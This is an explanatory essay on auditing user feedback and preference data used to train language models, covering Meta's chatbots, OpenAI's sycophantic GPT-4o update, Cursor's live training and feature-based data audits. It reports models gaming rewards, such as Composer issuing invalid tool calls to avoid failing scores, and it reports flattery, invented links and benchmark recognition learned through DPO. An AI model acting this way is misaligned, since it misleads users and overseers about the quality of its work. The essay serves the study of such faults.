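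The share of positive ratings also varies by use. It is very different for romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. To measure how much this matters, the auditor can train a second predictor that is given the conversation without the reply. Its accuracy shows how well ratings can be predicted from the conversation alone.

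That comparison would be useful for the heart predictor. Given one message with a heart and one without, it ranked the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the messages came from different conversations, and hearts cluster in emotional chat, recommendations and personal writing. An unknown part of the 85% must come from telling these kinds of conversation apart from others. Han and colleagues tested whether training on single rated responses can teach a model to rank two answers to the same prompt, and accuracy was only about 3% lower than with training on pairs. But they made their data by keeping one response at random from each pair in an existing preference dataset, so, unlike with real hearts, a model could not use the prompt to predict the label.

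Users' moods also carry over from earlier turns. A user who was already happy may rate a mediocre reply highly, and the reward model then learns to score the user's mood. Auditors can group conversations by the sentiment of the user's latest message to see how much of the rating that sentiment explains. Randomising which of two replies a user sees at that point is a firmer test, because the earlier conversation is then the same on average for both, and any difference in ratings comes from the replies.

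### What an A/B test measures

Random assignment removes many of these problems, which is why companies trust A/B tests. The details of the metric still matter. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests and reported two measures of engagement:

breadth = average over all users of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

If engagement is measured in messages, depth is the average number sent by users who engage at all, so a model can raise it by driving casual users away. Suppose 50 heavy users send 20 messages each and 50 light users send two each. Depth is 11. If a new model causes half the light users to stop sending messages, depth rises to 14, a gain of 27%, even though total messages fall from 1,100 to 1,050. Breadth would fall and reveal the problem, so the two metrics should be reported together. Reporting messages per assigned user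 would be simpler still.

More messages don't necessarily mean happier users. In the Google study, conversations in which developers sounded unhappy averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive conversations and four for neutral ones. People writing code want to finish, while people chatting with a fictional character may not, so an auditor has to establish what length means for each use separately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Their distress may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way a metric that counts usage gives these people's conversations the most weight.

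The unit of analysis affects how much confidence a result deserves. Han and colleagues assigned users to models at random but calculated significance as if each prompt were independent. One enthusiastic user can leave several hearts, so the paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The 9.7% gain from the smaller weight was barely significant even by that method. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up each user's activity first. Converting percentages to counts also helps. The 28% gain in hearts was about 280 extra hearts per million replies, while the loss of helpfulness affected the model's answers in general.

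The failure of Meta's version 12 shows how a lab can use a live test to check its reward models. For each version, the table gives the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred it to its predecessor, both on user traffic and on internal traffic from staff and contractors. It also gives the change in depth in the live test.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in depth |
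|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

For version 12, breadth rose only 0.05%, and the 95% interval for the change in depth was about −5.6% to −0.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that RL had led the model to produce responses that the reward model scored unreliably. They capped reward-model win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a wide gap between user and internal traffic as a warning.

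The gap looks like a better rule than the 65% ceiling. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and did very well in live tests, although Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the ceiling. Only version 12 had a gap near 27 points. One failure is weak evidence for any threshold, but a lab can compute both numbers before release with little effort. Other predictors trained on similar traffic probably won't provide an independent check. In a small study, predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation agreed closely with the preference model, and their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

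### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model that passed its engagement tests and was still a failure.

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including the thumbs-based reward, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions and picked a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily.

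OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each model before launch, and some said the new one felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that these testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style. But the reporters' sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, the release process included no sycophancy test, the measured results were good, and the company overruled the doubts.

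OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which it considered more serious. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about a day.

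The cause of the flattery is less certain than most retellings suggest. OpenAI's explanation that its primary reward had been diluted was only an "early assessment", and the company also thought memory had made the flattery worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes the obvious experiment of retraining the same model without the thumbs reward.

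One limitation of the A/B test was that it compared HH only with the model already in use, which had problems of its own. OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An auditor should therefore test each candidate against a fixed older model as well as its predecessor.

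The test was also short. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery that users enjoy on the first day may become tiresome or dangerous within a month.

Averages also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B arm of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. If the new model worsened the condition of all of them, overall satisfaction scores would not visibly change, and if they also used it more, engagement would go up. Finding such harm requires searching conversations for signs of distress, which OpenAI wasn't yet doing.

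OpenAI changed its release rules in response. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These rules are sensible, but they work only if someone is willing to apply them to a popular model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

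### Training on live feedback every few hours

Cursor runs a much faster loop. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, updates Composer, runs automatic tests and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

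The loop also taught Composer two ways of avoiding bad scores. Composer issues tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. The training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a task has a 30% chance of earning +1 and a 70% chance of earning −1, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

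In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because a question could never earn a penalty for bad code. The team saw on a monitoring chart that the share of responses containing edits had fallen, and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. A chart of how often each new model asks questions would have revealed either problem.

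Both of Cursor's cases are selection problems like the one in the thumbs example, except that here the model influences which of its responses get a score. The auditor should list every rule that drops or ignores an example and check whether the model can trigger it on purpose. Checking the totals behind any rate also helps. Cursor says an earlier live-trained model, which suggests code as programmers type, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of typing, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer. If the number of suggestions had fallen by half, the same rise in acceptance rate would have hidden a large drop in accepted suggestions.

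Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people with work to do notice when a model cheats. Each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is fairly convincing for code, where a broken tool call annoys the programmer straight away. It is much less convincing for flattery or false reassurance, which work because they satisfy the user. Slow drift could also go unnoticed if each checkpoint is compared only with the one before, since Cursor at its fastest pace would produce more than thirty checkpoints during a seven-day A/B test. Here too, the remedy is to keep an older model for weeks as a reference.

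### What paid raters miss

Despite these faults in user feedback, Han and colleagues argue against relying on paid raters alone. Expert annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their judgements may not match what ordinary users need. Users know what they were trying to do and find out whether the answer worked.

The model behind Meta's characters often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, or added translations nobody had requested. The preference model made this worse because it favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected failures from live traffic, trained on them, and added preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the language error rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

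Complaints are probably the most useful part of user feedback. *WildReward* found negative feedback, such as pointing out an error, in about 17% of users' follow-ups in a sample of WildChat messages, and no explicit feedback in 82%. Positive comments were very rare. Nam and colleagues found usable sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the share that had a thumbs rating. Their automatic labels agreed with human readers for 85% of negative messages but only 69% of positive ones. The method needs care because it initially labelled pasted error messages as anger, and because a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer.

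A complaint usually identifies something to investigate, whereas users might give a thumbs-up for almost anything, from a correct answer to a nice goodbye. A lab can therefore read complaints closely without using them as a reward. In OpenAI's case, ratings and return visits from a small group of users favoured HH, but within three days of its full release, far more users were explaining in plain words what was wrong with it.

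## Finding what preference data teaches before training on it

By the time users complain about a fault, the model has already learned it. An auditor can look for faults in the preference pairs before training, when they are easier to remove. This is difficult because a dataset may contain several hundred thousand pairs. If a bad pattern appears in one pair in a thousand, a random sample of 300 will miss it about three times out of four.

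### Counting known features

The easiest check is to count how often a feature appears in chosen and rejected responses. Nie and colleagues do this for Meta's character chatbots with "artifact features", small functions that either check a response for something, such as the phrase "I feel like", or count something in it, such as emojis. The team compares chosen responses with rejected ones, and candidate answers that passed its SFT filter with those that failed. It then tracks the same features in the model's output after SFT, DPO and RL to see whether any stage shifted them.

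Auditors should compare the chosen and rejected responses within each pair. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs, emojis appear in 3,000 chosen responses and 2,000 rejected ones. If 1,500 pairs have emojis on both sides, those pairs provide no evidence about whether raters like emojis. In the 2,000 pairs where only one response has emojis, raters chose that response 1,500 times, or 75% of the time. The raw totals understate this preference, because only 60% of all responses with emojis were chosen.

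Counting specific features works well once somebody has noticed a problem, but it misses any feature nobody has thought to count. Meta's AI characters overused stock phrases such as "OMG" (4.1%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). The team wrote a program to reduce these phrases in the SFT data and RL prompts, which cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%. The share of replies with emojis also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team brought it down by changing its annotation guidelines and data mix.

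### Letting the data suggest the features

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find features that nobody listed. It has three steps.

The first step converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the difference as a few features:

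difference = embedding(A) − embedding(B)

features = the largest few values of (encoder × difference)

reconstruction = decoder × features

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder, which are tables of numbers, to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original difference. The network has 32 features, but on average only four can be active per pair. Under that limit, the reconstruction is best when each feature represents a pattern that recurs across many pairs, such as one response refusing and the other complying. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when B does.

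In the second step, a language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what separates the responses. Because a description can sound plausible and still be wrong, a second model reads 300 other pairs and judges, from the description alone, which response has more of the feature. Movva and colleagues keep a description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when the team replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. Even for the autoencoder, the average correlation was only 0.33, so an auditor should use the descriptions only to choose which pairs to read.

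The third step brings in the raters' choices. For each feature, the team fits a logistic regression:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

A positive β means raters tended to choose the response with more of the feature. Many raters prefer longer answers, so without the length term, features that mostly track length would show up as preferences. To make β easier to interpret, the team converts it into the change in win rate between cases where A has more of the feature and cases where B does, holding the difference in length fixed.

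### What the pairs can and cannot measure

The first two steps don't need labels. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways paired responses differ. Expressed preferences are the differences that also predict which response won.

How a lab generates responses determines what it can measure. Raters for two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its responses differ more in content, such as whether they are optimistic or critical. A lab can check how its responses differ before it pays anyone to label them.

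This regression can't detect a preference for or against a feature that never varies within pairs. If both answers in every pair are equally flattering, the labels don't show whether raters like flattery. A reward model trained on those labels may still favour or penalise it. RL may later produce both flattering and blunt answers, and the reward model will score them without any evidence about which raters would prefer.

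Deliberately removing a difference from preference data can also keep the reward model from learning about it. Nie and colleagues filter their generated pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model doesn't learn to rely on those features. This is sensible, but a reward model that only compares answers with similar numbers of emojis may not learn that thirty is too many. For any behaviour the lab worries about, the auditor should check that some pairs differ in it, and ask for new pairs if none do.

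### What raters favoured

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the features they found. LMArena is the newer name for Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF is an early set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data uses upvotes as preferences.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
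|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown headings, lists or bold | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual content | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
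| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

The figure for refusals compares how often a response wins when it refuses with how often it wins when its rival refuses. If neither position has an advantage, a 31-point gap means the refusing response wins about 35% of the time and its rival about 65%.

Several of these preferences would worry an auditor. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal values, they found that the refusals were mostly correct and that people had overwhelmingly chosen the unsafe alternative. Removing every pair with an explicit refusal didn't change the separate preference for sexual content. The preference for optimism without criticism in Community Alignment could easily teach a model to praise a bad business plan. In HH-RLHF, raters may have wanted an answer when a good one was available, but a model could learn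 from their choices never to admit doubt.

Preferences also differ between datasets. HH-RLHF raters penalised answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's voters penalised refusals. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on LMArena and Reddit but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and opposite preferences might cancel out in the mixture and look like indifference, so an auditor should analyse each dataset separately.

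### Correlation is enough to cause trouble

The sustainability result probably reflects raters rejecting advice that was beside the point, rather than hostility to environmentalism. About three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, the user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and the rejected answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand. In another, the user wanted help building a first website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

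Neither a regression nor a model trained on the raters' choices can establish why they chose as they did. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that merely correlates with winning. A reward model trained on these pairs might give lower scores to responses about sustainability even when a user asks how to cut their emissions. So the hidden pressure is real whether or not the feature caused the raters' choices.

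The remedy depends on the cause. If raters dislike sustainability as a topic, the lab has to decide whether to follow that preference. If they dislike irrelevant mentions of it, the lab can add pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the better answer discusses it. To find out which is true, the lab could ask raters to compare nearly identical answers, only one of which mentions sustainability, using some prompts where the topic matters and some where it doesn't.

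### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured coverage by using the features to predict raters' choices. Their metric, AUC, is the probability that response A's predicted score is higher in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions from the features averaged 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data.

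On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this ranged from 93% on LMArena to only 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor who found nothing alarming among the HH-RLHF features would therefore still not know most of what a reward model learns from that data. The unexplained part may depend partly on the prompt, which the method ignores, and partly on whether the answer is correct, which embeddings are unlikely to represent. The method is therefore a poor way to find out whether raters prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, which is one of the most important things to know about a reward signal.

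The number of features also matters more for an audit than for a summary. The autoencoder found 24 distinct, well-described differences in Community Alignment with 32 features and 72 with 128. The team prefers the smaller network because the larger one was no better at predicting raters' choices. But a rare harmful preference would barely affect overall accuracy, so an auditor should run the larger one as well.

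Raters' explanations provide some outside support. For 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment, a language model checked whether the rater's written reason matched any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% when it checked four randomly chosen inactive features instead. The high rate for random features suggests the matching was fairly lenient, but the gap is too large to be chance.

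Inverse Constitutional AI, developed by Findeis and colleagues, shows a language model individual preference pairs, asks it for principles that could explain the choices, and then groups and ranks the proposed principles. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, using the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length and the other features from the same method, 43 of the 50 features from their method significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI.

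Inverse Constitutional AI tended to propose broad principles, such as answering directly with specifics, and missed the LMArena preferences for unsafe answers and for Markdown. A language model asked to explain a choice will probably give a respectable reason, even when the real reason is that someone wanted the explicit story. Movva and colleagues were comparing Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method, which did not do better everywhere. On one safety dataset, each method had eight significant features when tested separately. When both sets were in the same regression, all eight features from Inverse Constitutional AI remained significant, compared with four of theirs, so it is reasonable to run both methods.

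### Relabelling the worst pairs

Because each feature has a value for each pair, an auditor can trace a suspicious preference to the examples behind it. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal values, making the refusal the preferred response. They trained a small reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Performance in other areas, including mathematics and instruction following, did not measurably change.

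The 37-percentage-point gain shows that a small part of a large dataset can do a lot of damage. But the edited reward model still failed more than half the safety comparisons, and the team did not train a policy with it. Swapping labels by score alone also rewards any needless refusals among the 1,000 pairs. A lab should have people read the pairs before it swaps their labels, which is manageable for a set this small.

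The same votes also rank models on LMArena's leaderboard. After the team relabelled the 1,000 pairs and recomputed the ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company that uses arena votes to choose between release candidates would therefore select for compliance with unsafe requests, even if it never trained on the votes.

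### Predicting what DPO will amplify

A preference among raters may not affect the trained model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect before training, then trained the model and checked. Data attribution works backwards from a behaviour the model has already learned. The researchers' employer, Goodfire, is building the prediction technique into a commercial product, which it promotes in *Predictive Data Debugging*, so the research paper is the better guide to what the numbers mean.

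The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the non-profit institute Ai2 made and used to train its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 (2026) says access to the individual pairs was essential for tracing faults to their source. Heuristics and an automatic judge played a large part in building Dolci, so its faults don't simply reflect what users like. Dolci is therefore a good test of the method but weaker evidence about user feedback.

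Movva and colleagues used embeddings from a separate model, which may represent differences that the policy ignores. Bhalla and colleagues instead applied a sparse autoencoder to the internal activations of the policy itself, after SFT and before DPO. The search that worked best has four steps:

1. Run both responses in each pair through the policy and record which of about 65,000 features are active, and on what share of the tokens.
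2. Group features that tend to be active together, because single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour. This produced 814 feature groups.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics according to which features are active in either response, ignoring which response was preferred.
4. For each topic and feature group, compare the chosen responses with the rejected ones.

The third step has to ignore the preferences because the fourth step tests them. Sorting the pairs by what separates chosen from rejected responses would guarantee that each topic showed a difference. The comparison in the fourth step uses two quantities:

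pair score = (features only in the chosen response − features only in the rejected response) ÷ features in the group

effect = average pair score within the topic − average pair score elsewhere

A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of a response's tokens. If a group has 20 features linked to refusals, and one is present only in the chosen response and nine only in the rejected response, the pair scores (1 − 9)/20 = −0.4. If pairs about crime stories average −0.3 and all other pairs average −0.05, the effect is −0.25, which means the data discourages refusals more strongly in crime stories than elsewhere.

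Subtracting the outside average removes dataset-wide patterns, such as chosen responses being longer and activating more features. It would also remove a real preference that was equally strong in every topic, so if the data rewarded flattery equally everywhere, the measured effect would be zero. An auditor should therefore also check the unsubtracted averages.

Bhalla and colleagues keep only effects that point in the same direction in both halves of the data. In a second search, they start from types of prompt and examine how chosen responses differ from rejected ones on each type. This can separate a reward for refusing dangerous requests, which is desirable, from a reward for refusing ordinary requests for advice.

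To check the predictions, the team trained the model with DPO, sampled its responses to Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much each feature group had changed. For the first search, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes between feature groups (R² = 0.9). For the prompt-based search, R² was 0.58. This search often finds types of prompt that make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

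Large, common changes in style can produce an R² as high as 0.9 even if the predictions miss something rare, so the score doesn't mean that the method catches 90% of harmful behaviours. The prompts came from the training dataset, so the result doesn't show whether a behaviour spreads to unfamiliar settings. Goodfire also advertises that the method predicts what RL will amplify, but the experiments used DPO. In RL, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and these may differ from each other in ways that the original pairs didn't.

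### The faults in Dolci

The first search found that Dolci often rewards compliance with unsafe requests. Many of the pairs use fiction as an excuse. One prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, models refused fewer harmful requests on standard tests, but they also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals that many users would welcome.

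The prompt-based search found that when users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the chosen responses tended to contain more links. After DPO, the model also supplied more links, and manual inspection showed that almost all of them were invented. The preference for links may have been reasonable when the links worked, but the model learned to produce text that looked like a useful source. An invented link is worse for someone seeking help in a crisis than a suggestion to search for a local service.

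Another group of prompts contained pseudo-profound or nonsensical ideas about physics. The model responded to these neutrally before DPO but praised the user afterwards. Its scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed, partly because they were already high after SFT. A lab that relied on those tests would have concluded that DPO had no effect on flattery.

The search also turned up data that taught the model to recognise which benchmark a question came from, which could make its test results less trustworthy. The oddest find was a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The data favoured responses that described the scene in detail over refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories more readily. This is mostly harmless, but it is an example of a behaviour that nobody would have written a test for.

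### Removing what the audit finds

Bhalla and colleagues tested four remedies. Data filtering removes the offending examples or words. Inoculation prompting requests the unwanted behaviour during training. Activation steering changes the policy's internal activations during training so that they already express the behaviour, which leaves less for the policy to learn. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward:

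new reward = old reward − λ × (score for the unwanted concept)

The odds rule helps explain why this can work. Suppose β is 0.2 and a response has a reward advantage of 0.3, 0.2 from being more accurate and 0.1 from using emojis. Training multiplies its odds by e^(0.3/0.2), or about 4.5. Subtracting the part due to emojis reduces the multiplier to e^(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7, and keeps the reward for accuracy. The calculation assumes the two parts are separate, and in real data they often aren't.

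The team tested the remedies on a fault they had planted, modelled on a real case in which a model developed a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to mention goblins, and replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs with new ones in which only the chosen response mentioned them. The SFT step was necessary because DPO did not easily teach a habit that the model never showed. After both stages, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a set of capability tests. All four remedies greatly reduced how often it did so.

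The paper's evidence mainly concerns fixing a known fault, although Goodfire presents the result as proof that the method can also find one. To detect goblins, the researchers had a language model write answers with and without them, then computed the average difference in the policy's activations, so they had specified in advance what to look for. A convincing test of detection would have one team plant a fault and another search for it without knowing what it was.

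Real faults were harder to remove. Reward shaping worked best for refusals. It made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters more likely to refuse harmful requests and kept much of the capability gained from DPO. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, and the team dropped it from that experiment. Attempts to discourage a single formatting habit, such as bold text, usually reduced tables and emojis too, because the methods acted on a broader concept of style.

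The best remedy for the faults tied to particular prompts reduced invented links, but not to their level before DPO. Average scores for physics flattery, the fan fiction and benchmark recognition also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that these behaviours overlap with others that the data rewards. Flattery about physics is partly general flattery, and Dolci contained few other clear examples to help isolate it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy only brought it back to roughly its level after SFT, and very large penalties made the model less capable.

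The model still wrote the fan fiction even when the team filtered the matching examples out of the preference pairs. The team then adapted its search to SFT data, which has no rejected responses to compare, and found a much larger cluster of the same stories there. The model had probably learned the genre before DPO began, and other preference pairs that rewarded fan fiction may have been enough to strengthen the tendency.

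## Using disagreement among raters and users

An average preference can hide a split among raters. If most raters slightly prefer a gentle answer and a few strongly prefer a blunt one, the average shows only a preference for the gentle answer. Such splits are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) published individual raters' labels for two datasets that had previously included only combined results. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the team set aside pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

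Labs often take a majority vote among raters and treat the dissenting ratings as noise. Whether that makes sense depends on why the raters disagreed. Suppose they compare two replies to a weak business plan, one warm and one candid, and split evenly.

| Cause | What happened | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Some raters clicked without reading | Remove those labels or give them less weight |
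| Rater quirks | Some raters pick the longer reply, whatever it contains | Correct for the habit or recruit different raters |
| Unclear instructions | Some raters took "helpful" to mean supportive, others informative | Rewrite the instructions and collect new labels |
| Real differences | Some people want encouragement, others want criticism | Keep the disagreement and decide how the model should handle it |

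The wrong remedy can make things worse. A lab that deletes minority labels as careless may be deleting the people who wanted candour.

### Asking the same rater twice

The simplest way to detect carelessness is to show raters the same pair again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

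Repeat labels also show how much disagreement between raters to expect from chance. If a rater picks their favourite with probability p each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is:

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. Two equally inconsistent raters with identical tastes would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. Random slips alone would make raters repeat their own choices as often as they match each other. If a lab instead finds that raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time but match each other only 65% of the time, the 15-point gap must come from lasting differences between them, such as quirks, tastes or readings of the instructions, unless the raters remembered their earlier answers.

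Careful raters can still give inconsistent scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 57% of the cases to content that gave people nothing to have a preference about, and 32% to responses that people could reasonably judge in more than one way. Only 9% looked like misreading or confusion about the task. For the greetings, it makes more sense to remove the item from the data than to exclude the rater.

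Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change what a lab counts as harmful. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from how consistency is measured, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

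### What agreement statistics leave out

Labs usually summarise agreement between raters with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters choose the same response in 70% of pairs and would match in 50% by chance, κ is 0.4. Weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can handle any number of raters, including raters who each label only some of the items.

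A low alpha doesn't show why raters disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were, and alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Raters gave stable answers when they saw a pair again with the order reversed, and in the second round they gave the top score in 15 of 16 judgements of identical responses. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, and the raters probably had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

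Consistency checks can't catch raters who misinterpret a criterion because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may be perfectly consistent. A lab can instead ask raters to explain a few choices, or give half of them clearer instructions and see whether agreement rises.

### Habits of individual raters

A lab that records who made each choice can estimate each person's preferences. Movva and colleagues extended their regression on Community Alignment by giving each rater a separate coefficient for a feature. They assumed that these coefficients were normally distributed, with a standard deviation, τ, that measures how much raters differ. The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists, with a τ of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive. Raters strongly preferred lists overall, but an estimated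 18% preferred paragraphs.

Many raters label too few pairs for a reliable individual estimate. Partial pooling addresses this by pulling each estimate towards the group average, most strongly for raters with the least data. *PEBS* (2026) uses this method to calibrate each rater's scores, and warns that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average rater who matches no real person.

These coefficients measure differences between raters, but they don't distinguish raters' quirks from tastes that users share. For that, the lab needs to ask a random sample of users. If about 18% of users also prefer paragraphs, the raters are reflecting a real difference in what people want. The lab could also compare labels from the start and end of long sessions, since a preference for short answers that appears only after two hours is probably due to fatigue. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference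 Data* (2026) considers whether such changes in a rater's state during annotation distort labels.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater who shares a user's mistake will tend to favour the answer that agrees with it. They conjecture that preference data makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Users who click thumbs-up are normally rating responses to their own prompts. A lab could test the conjecture by having other people label the same responses and comparing how often each group prefers the ones that agree with the user.

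### Overused words

Disagreement among raters won't reveal a quirk they all share. Language models' overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate" may come from such a quirk.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a small pretrained Llama model and the version Meta trained as an assistant, partly with DPO, continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The assistant used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the pretrained model. It used 814 words significantly more than the pretrained model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its continuations than in the human-written originals.

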